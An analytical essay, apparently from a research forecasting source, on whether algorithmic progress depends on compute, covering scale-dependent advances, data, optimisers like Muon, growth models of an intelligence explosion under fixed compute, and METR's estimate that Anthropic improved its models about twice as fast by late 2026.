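Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, contrasts the 3.5-fold gain from the first three changes with gains of 10 to 50-fold or more from scale-dependent advances. Only the 3.5-fold figure comes from experiments in the study, which Josephson co-wrote, and the larger figures come from other people's papers. The team calculated a gain of 20 to 50-fold for the transformer, the design behind modern language models, from the translation results in the original 2017 paper. It gave a gain of 7 to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each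 token. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differed in many other ways.

The measured results don't fit the two categories neatly. The three supposedly scale-independent changes lost about half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower error than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.93 and 0.96. The experiments also used only two model sizes and short training runs, which are too little to establish a trend.

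Josephson suggests that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. Because gains multiply, it makes more sense to divide them on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. On that scale, the team's estimates for the transformer, sparse attention and mixture of experts add up to about 85% of the 3.5-fold gain.

The transformer, the biggest of these advances, did not need much compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated that all the experiments in the transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. That is about a seventh of the compute in one of Hugging Face's standard small tests. The transformer already matched the best translation systems of 2017 with far less compute, although its advantage later grew. A scale-dependent idea can therefore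 show some of its advantage in small experiments.

Josephson accepts that companies don't need constant frontier runs to find such ideas, and thinks "mid-scale" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s probably give enough signal when researchers have good taste. That would make x well above 1 for a large company but leave small laboratories at a disadvantage.

### Two changes behind most of the progress

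Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that software progress had cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible. In small models, the changes they tested, including the transformer, together cut the compute needed only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

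The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its efficiency gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy error target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of a 2023 frontier model, the researchers estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training text, and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

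An influential 2020 study extrapolated from its experiments that companies should spend extra compute mostly on larger models. A 2022 study found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, and later researchers traced the 2020 study's error partly to the small size of the models in its experiments. Companies following the 2020 advice in 2023 would have needed 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same performance.

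Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make it harder both to benefit from new algorithms and to discover them. Their evidence is much stronger for the first claim. If the transformer's gain grows with scale, a company that stops scaling up misses any further gain. But they detected the transformer's faster improvement using models hundreds of times smaller than those that companies now consider small. A researcher can test an idea at several sizes and measure how its benefit changes, without running it at full scale.

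Extrapolating from small experiments works better for large effects than for small ones. Suppose the gain from an idea grows as C^0.4, where C is compute. Over five orders of magnitude, the gain grows 100-fold. If the researcher's estimate of the exponent is 25% too high or too low, the predicted growth is 316-fold or 32-fold, and either would justify a larger test. But for an idea that saves 20%, a tiny error in the exponent can turn a saving into a loss.

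The 3,360-fold total relies on the same kind of extrapolation, since the largest LSTM runs used under 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 models used over 10^22. The two main changes still account for most of the gain when the researchers vary the difference between the exponents by 25%. Poor settings for the LSTMs would be a bigger concern. For example, researchers long thought that one standard training method was much worse than another for transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap.

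Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of software progress depend on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as companies scale up, even if no one invents anything new, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

### Selection bias

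Another problem with the 22,000-fold estimate is that it comes from comparing published models, whose developers chose how much compute and data to use. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good software in a given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that a company may decide how far to scale up after learning how good its algorithms are, perhaps from small experiments.

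If companies with better algorithms tend to use less data, estimates will understate the value of data and overstate how much of the improvement comes from progress over time. The errors reverse if those companies tend to use more data. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 93% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

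Nobody knows the real correlation, but two estimates of how error falls with more data offer a hint. In controlled experiments, error falls with the amount of data to the power 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce a threefold yearly improvement to about 13% a year. Whitfill stresses that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

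Experiments avoid this bias because researchers choose the algorithms and compute themselves. The 7.9-fold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' small models is about 21% a year over eleven years. This is close to Whitfill's corrected figure, but it excludes gains from better data and the extra gains at larger scale, so we can't infer the rate at the frontier from it.

### The role of data

Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence puts software progress at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. The two models don't look different enough for better algorithms to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI attributes much of it to scale-dependent changes and better data, but doubts that the numbers can be fully reconciled.

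The argument for data comes largely from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text, and increasingly with text written by other models. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so this method helps companies catch up more than it helps them advance the frontier.

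Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a direct test that paired model designs and training methods with public datasets, each from different years, and trained models on up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data brought a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains therefore overlap considerably when measured in compute, although Patel and Han found that their effects on benchmark scores mostly add up.

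Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could test many improvements in data by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. If most progress comes from improvements of this kind, labour may be able to replace a lot of compute.

But the best data for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Hugging Face had already found that scientific papers could make small models worse. In Patel and Han's tests, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, which has only about 9 billion tokens. They expect the Pile to give better results at larger scale, where training would have to repeat OpenWebText many times. Larger models can also learn from lower-quality text that would waste a small model's limited capacity.

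Patel and Han warn that their result doesn't prove that work on models mattered little. Many changes to model design stop training from failing when companies use more chips, longer texts or more parameters. Such changes may save no compute in a small model that would have trained without them, so a small test can't show how much they are worth.

Data is a third input that neither compute nor cognitive labour can fully replace. Researchers can improve a fixed stock of web text only so much by filtering it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it from accelerating.

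### Muon's route to large models

Muon, an optimiser (a rule for changing a model's parameters during training), is the best counterexample to the view that small experiments mislead. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the model has only 124 million parameters. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, was later trained with a variant of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model because training progressed faster and was more stable.

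Muon is also a rare success among proposed replacements for Adam, the standard optimiser. Researchers proposed such replacements for about ten years, and in the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), the mathematician Michael Crawshaw describes the results as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Muon's success shows that small tests can find a good idea, but we can infer little from it about how often such tests are right.

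Many of the failures had more to do with poor experiments than with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, the usual version of Adam. Adjusting one setting in a common AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as those reported for many new optimisers. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from Muon and similar methods also shrank with scale, from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

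In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They worked out how each optimiser's settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. The gain from Muon stayed near 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they followed these rules, but quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

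This is a case of thinking that raises x. The optimiser and the size of the experiments were much the same, but better theory changed what the small results implied for larger models. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes a way to apply similar rules that takes little compute. Researchers search a wide range of settings on a narrow model, then shrink the range each time they double the width.

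Much uncertainty remains. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% change in a language model's error can correspond to a 40% change in compute, so a slightly mistuned setting can hide the whole benefit of Muon. Their largest model is also far smaller than frontier models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reports a small change to Muon whose benefit generally grew with scale, reaching a 30% saving in training steps at 930 million parameters. Nobody can tell from those runs alone whether the trend continues for another thousandfold increase in compute.

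Results from small experiments sometimes don't hold at frontier scale. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Companies pay for larger tests because of such failures.

### Ideas that are cheap to test

Barnett examined 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Both models were among the best open models at release, so many ideas from small experiments do reach large models.

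Published experiments also shrank relative to the frontier models that later used their results, as we would expect if x was rising. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold.

However, Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. The totals leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, which may have used far more compute. The list also includes only ideas that worked, so it can't show how many others passed a small test and failed a large one.

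Some ideas need very little extrapolation. A quarter of Barnett's innovations used negligible compute, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers don't have to train a model to find out whether such a change harms the model, although they may need many chips briefly to measure the speedup. In parts of inference research, they can also measure speed gains directly. The original multi-query attention paper, for instance, reported that the method cut the time to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, but researchers still have to train models to find out whether quality suffers.

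Post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a useful assistant or reasoner, takes little compute to study for a different reason. Researchers can start every experiment from the same trained basic model, so they don't have to repeat the compute-heavy first stage. Epoch AI's review lists estimated gains of 5 to 30-fold for individual post-training methods and about tenfold for early reasoning models, although reasoning models also cost more to run.

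These experiments still need a capable model to start from. Epoch AI's review suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. A company with fixed compute could run many post-training experiments on its best existing model, but it might miss methods that work only on a stronger one. Post-training is also using more compute as companies expand reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, so researchers may eventually have to extrapolate from smaller post-training experiments too.

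## If AI does the cognitive work, will fixed compute stop progress from accelerating?

Suppose AI systems could do all the cognitive labour in AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. An AI company would gain the equivalent of many new researchers at once, and each software improvement would let it run more of them on the same chips. Research would almost certainly speed up, but whether it would keep accelerating depends on σ and on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

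### Speed-up, acceleration and explosion

Suppose software now improves threefold a year, so that a given result takes a third as much compute each year. After a *one-off speed-up*, software might improve ninefold a year, for good or until progress slowed again. In a *self-sustaining acceleration*, the rate keeps rising without any more chips or people, for example from threefold one year to ninefold the next and 27-fold the year after. In an *explosion*, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. If one tenfold improvement took a year and each one after it took half as long as the last, an unlimited number would fit into two years.

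An explosion to infinite capabilities is a property of the equations, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects one in reality. The equations could still describe a period of very fast growth before some physical limit ended it.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, because it could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even full automation might not produce one, since ideas could get harder to find or some other input could run short.

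### The conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu describe software progress with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, F is research effort and λ allows for duplicated work, as before. The exponent φ describes how existing software affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ

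If φ is below 1, improving software by another 1% gets harder as software gets better, so growth slows unless research effort rises.

Once AI can replace human researchers, labour is H + A × K_inf / c, which is the human staff plus the AI copies that the company's inference compute can run. As A grows, the human staff become a negligible part of the total, and labour grows in proportion to A. The effect on research effort depends on σ. The last column of the table uses example values of φ = 0.3, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, where γ is the weight on compute.

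| σ | Research effort in the long run | Condition for an explosion | Left-hand side in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 | 0.3 |
| Exactly 1 | Grows as A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.7 |
| Above 1 | Grows as A | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1 |

Each condition comes from substituting long-run research effort into the growth equation and checking whether the growth rate rises with A. When σ = 1, for example, F^λ grows as A^((1−γ)λ), so the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ−1+(1−γ)λ). It rises with A only if that exponent is positive.

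When σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, so progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, they think an explosion is at least possible, although the evidence on φ and λ is mixed.

The sharp break at σ = 1 applies only in the very long run. With equal weights and σ at 0.99, the ceiling on research effort is about 6 × 10^29 times its starting level, which no real company would ever approach. For any realistic amount of labour, a company with this σ would behave almost as if σ were 1.

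The equation also leaves out part of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. In the equation, better software increases the number of AI researchers but doesn't make each one more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

### What recent growth rates imply

Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to estimate whether the condition holds. They write 1−β for φ, so a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If software has been improving at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This gives the *returns to research*, λ/β:

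λ/β = (growth of software) / (growth of research effort)

Their estimates of yearly growth, in natural logarithms, are 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software. These correspond to multiplying compute by 3.7, staff by 2.3 and software efficiency by 3 each year. They give compute an exponent of 0.67 because it takes roughly that share of research spending, and with σ at 1 the two should be equal. The returns are then

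1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Returns of 0.96 are just below 1, the level at which progress would sustain itself if research effort grew as fast as software quality. But with fixed compute, better software increases only the labour part of research effort, which has an exponent of 0.33. The effective returns are 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. Each improvement in software would therefore supply enough extra AI labour to offset only about a third of the added difficulty of finding the next one.

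The budget share behind the 0.67 could plausibly be from 0.59 to 0.75, which gives effective returns from 0.40 down to 0.23. The rate of software progress matters more. If software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's 2026 review suggests, the effective returns are 0.67. They reach 1 only if software improves about 32-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold but far above its central estimate.

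The calculation probably understates the returns, because it counts only OpenAI's researchers and chips, and the company also uses ideas from outside. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimated returns. They also measured inputs by the number of published papers and got returns of 1.89 for language models, but a third of that is still only 0.63.

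Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more optimistic about feedback loops overcoming diminishing returns. They assumed a σ of 1, which Davidson later described in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks as probably a bit too high.

### A large speed-up that fades

Effective returns below 1 rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, but progress could still become much faster for a while. With σ at 0.83 and equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research six times as fast, even though there is a ceiling on the speed-up. To see how long such a speed-up might last, suppose that λ is 1 and φ is 0, so the returns to research are 1, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate. Automation supplies 100 times the original labour, the labour supply then grows in proportion to software quality, and research compute stays fixed. The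 table shows software's growth rate as a multiple of today's.

| | At first | Once software is 10 times better | Once software is 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.83 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 2.58 | 35 | 33 | 32 |

With σ at 0.83, the first tenfold improvement takes about 11 months, compared with 25 at today's pace. By then progress has slowed to today's pace, because research effort is about ten times today's level, well below its ceiling of 32, but the next ideas are also ten times as hard to find. With σ at 1, a hundredfold improvement takes about 20 months instead of 50. A company or government would surely notice either speed-up, although neither sustains itself.

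When σ is 2.58, growth settles at about 32 times today's rate. It would keep accelerating if returns were slightly higher, but in this example they are exactly 1. Easy substitution between labour and compute is therefore not enough for an explosion.

### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck argument

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, sceptics used estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that AI-driven progress would fizzle out before software became even ten times as efficient. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about five times today's pace. Davidson's note for Forethought says economic estimates usually range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

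Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only a factor of about two, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory may need years to reorganise its work, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do so in days or weeks. They might still have to run experiments to find the best new way of working.

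Davidson also argues that the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. A σ of 0.5 implies that an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would only double the pace of progress. Davidson finds any maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible, is somewhat doubtful of anything below 30 times, and so puts the best guess for σ between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggests that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and about half of that range is below the 10 times that Davidson treats as the lowest plausible maximum.

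Estimates from manufacturing also concern the number of workers, while AI systems that do research may be faster and more capable than human researchers. In a small survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

Greenblatt made a related argument by imagining a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, then a company with the same chips and much faster and better staff should be able to progress faster than OpenAI by a similar factor, since it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better thinking ran out at exactly today's level.

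Davidson replied that it might not be a coincidence. The slow company would gain little from more chips because its staff couldn't write code quickly enough to use the ones they had. Real researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that it already limits them. Davidson still considered the thought experiment the strongest argument against a bottleneck from near-frontier experiments, since even the slow company could use spare chips for large automated searches. The exchange makes very low ceilings harder to believe, but neither side had data on how much faster a company with better researchers would progress.

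Davidson also argues that there are many ways to improve AI, and a company could concentrate on those that need the fewest experiments. For example, it might improve the software around a model instead of how it trains the model. Compute prevents an explosion only if it limits all of these methods. But some of them may soon reach their limits. If a program already gets 50% of a chip's peak speed, more cognitive work can at most double its speed.

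Overall, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better software as extra compute, would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, that is roughly four and a half years of progress at recent rates. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These estimates are reasonably consistent with each other, and someone who accepts them can expect a dramatic speed-up while thinking the more extreme outcomes unlikely.

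### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson also replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed amount of compute can run more experiments. If research compute and labour both become more productive in proportion to A, research effort also grows in proportion to A, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion then becomes φ + λ > 1, and there is no longer a fixed ceiling when σ is below 1.

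This makes an explosion possible in principle with strong complements, but it also changes how we should interpret past progress. If better software made experiments cheaper in the past, research effort grew faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed. Adding the 1.1 for software to the 1.3 for compute gives

1.1 / (0.67 × 2.4 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.58

The returns are now 0.58 and need no further reduction for fixed compute, because better software increases both inputs. This is higher than 0.32, but progress would still slow down. When σ is 1, the two methods always agree on whether progress would accelerate, and both require software to improve about 32-fold a year. Experiments that use less compute therefore matter most when σ is below 1, where they remove a ceiling that would otherwise be certain.

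The compute needed per experiment may also fall more slowly than the compute needed for AI labour. Many experiments consist mainly of training, while AI systems doing research use inference compute, so an advance that makes inference more efficient might do little for experiments. If σ is below 1 and the two kinds of efficiency improve at different rates, the slower one eventually determines how fast research can go.

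None of this helps if researchers need near-frontier experiments, unless the company temporarily stops making its best model more capable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but adds that nobody knows whether they must grow this way.

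Davidson argues that software progress probably doesn't require experiments near frontier scale, based on the decade to 2025. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments became scarcer, yet software progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the requirement, in which progress stops without more such experiments. However, the number of researchers was also growing, and some of the measured progress came from methods whose benefits increase with scale. With fixed compute, those benefits would stop increasing.

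### Waiting for results

Even with plenty of chips, researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for thinking and coding and six for training runs. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take six days, so it would be only 1.7 times as fast. Running more projects at once would produce more results but wouldn't shorten a project whose steps each depend on the one before.

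Researchers could get results sooner by running smaller experiments or by spreading each experiment over more chips. But when the number of chips is fixed, using more for one experiment leaves fewer for the others. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed also expected the time experiments take to limit progress, even with abundant AI labour.

Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard growth equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress almost immediately, but even an unlimited number of copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford would have to wait for their experiments to finish. They mention an alternative model, proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the benefit of a sudden increase in research effort depends on how good the software already is. This model prevents instant progress but is harder to fit to data.

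Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of feedback loops. If software grows at a rate f(A), then the time it takes to go from its present level, A₀, to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is A^1.1, the integral is finite, so software quality reaches infinity by a definite date. If f(A) is A × log A, growth is still faster than exponential, but the integral is infinite, so software quality stays finite at every date. Economists' models usually make f(A) a power of A, which leaves out this intermediate kind of growth.

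How quickly AI improves in calendar time depends on the *generation time*, which is how long it takes one AI system to help build an improved one. Suppose each generation takes three months and squares a capability score that starts at 10. The score would be 100 after three months, 10,000 after six and 100 million after nine. It would grow very fast but never become infinite, because only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Ord shows that a true explosion, in which the score becomes infinite in a finite time, requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

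Some loops could be very short. A better way to schedule AI agents might take effect the same day, while a new training method might need weeks of experiments and then a long training run. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can't shorten the loop any further.

### Agents and experiments on the same chips

The best way to divide a fixed stock of chips between AI agents and experiments also depends on σ. With a CES function, the split that gives the most research effort is

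(chips for agents) / (chips for experiments) = ((1−γ)/γ)^σ × (A/c)^(σ−1)

Suppose the weights are equal and the company's best split starts with half its chips running AI researchers and half running experiments. Software then becomes more efficient, so that A/c, the number of AI researchers that one unit of compute can run, rises 100-fold. If σ is 0.5, the company should cut the AI researchers' share of the chips to about 9%, because it needs experiments to keep all those researchers useful. If σ is 0.83, their share should fall to about 32%. If σ is 2.58, they should get almost every chip.

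Researchers could therefore infer σ from a company's choices, much as they could from its spending on staff and compute. But the reported 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding agents is hard to use for this. Agents became able to do work they previously couldn't do at all, which would raise their share whatever the value of σ.

Automation may make research more sensitive to the supply of compute, because automated researchers run on chips. Greenblatt guessed that cutting a company's compute to a fifth would make research by its human staff about two times slower and fully automated research about 3.5 times slower. The human estimate gives compute an exponent of about 0.43 to 0.5, since 5^0.43 is 2.0 and 5^0.5 is 2.2. With automated research, the cut also leaves the company with a fifth as many researchers. Greenblatt added an exponent of 0.25 for this,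 which is low because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The total exponent of 0.75 (0.5 + 0.25) gives a factor of 3.3, which Greenblatt rounded up because less compute might also make the automated researchers slower.

These numbers are guesses, although Greenblatt got the same total from exponents implied by a survey for the forecast *AI 2027*. They apply to a moderate change in compute, so they can't show whether there is a ceiling. By the same reasoning, five times as much compute would speed up automated research more than it would speed up human research. Even if fixed compute doesn't stop AI labour from accelerating progress, a company with automated researchers would have good reason to buy more chips.

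### A 2026 model with many bottlenecks

Cunningham and colleagues include five possible bottlenecks in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Research might run short of human labour, research compute or inference compute. A shortage of training compute or data might also keep better algorithms from producing more capable models. Instead of choosing a value for σ, they ask how strong the feedback loop is at a given moment. Progress accelerates if

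(returns to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of software on capabilities) > 1

They estimate the returns to research at 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the effect of software on capabilities at 6.5. The product is therefore above 1 if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

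The best available estimate of that increase is about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the fourfold figure is too high, and conclude that the loop wasn't strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but was getting stronger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise says that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

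This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But making staff four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast. If labour has an exponent of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the 9% becomes about 3%. So experiments affect the result even though the model has no separate number for them.

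Passing the threshold might also bring only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that stage's compute to almost nothing would roughly halve the total, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the other stage too.

Training compute could limit progress in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the size of the training run:

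C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability can't exceed the square of training compute, however good the algorithms become. Fixed compute would then limit capability. This assumption exaggerates the finding that the largest past algorithmic advances helped large models most. But researchers may have found so many advances of that kind because their companies kept building larger models. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs.

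Another version of the model doesn't assume fixed compute. Revenue from more capable AI pays for more chips and data, so a company's progress could accelerate even if the software feedback loop couldn't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect large economic feedback loops to be slower than the software loop.

### A 2026 model without experiments

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines a different bottleneck by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this model, progress can accelerate only if AI both takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and becomes cheaper to run quickly enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the human tasks limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, an AI company has to spread the same limited AI labour over more of them.

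Each condition holds if its returns are above 1. The returns to efficiency are 1.07, which is the growth of AI's efficiency (0.92 a year) divided by the growth of research staff (0.86). The returns to capability are 3.45. Tadepalli calculates them mainly from how quickly AI has become able to do longer tasks, and estimates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above, and both ranges extend below 1.

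In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

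This model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so the 49% figure in effect depends on the assumption that experiments never run short. Ho and Whitfill's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. If research inputs include experiments, they grew by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, which lowers the returns to efficiency from 1.07 to 0.80. If compute for experiments also stays fixed and labour has an exponent of one third, the returns fall to 0.27.

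## Has AI labour sped up progress inside AI companies so far?

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Tadepalli replied that research compute probably caused much of the increase that METR attributed to AI. There is less evidence from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it is mixed.

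### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about fifteen employees. The records covered benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, AI use and when each model became available to most employees. The availability dates matter because the company never released some of the models its staff were using. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not test the unreleased models itself.

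Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

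Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks, all of which would be useful for estimating σ.

### About twice the earlier pace

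METR bases its public case on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
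| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different analytical choices, such as how to spread task difficulty along the scale. Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. An acceleration of only 10% is consistent with the public scores. Most of the team settled on a doubling after also considering evidence that Anthropic later redacted.

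The fall to 1.4 with all developers included has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make a comparison across companies misleading. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

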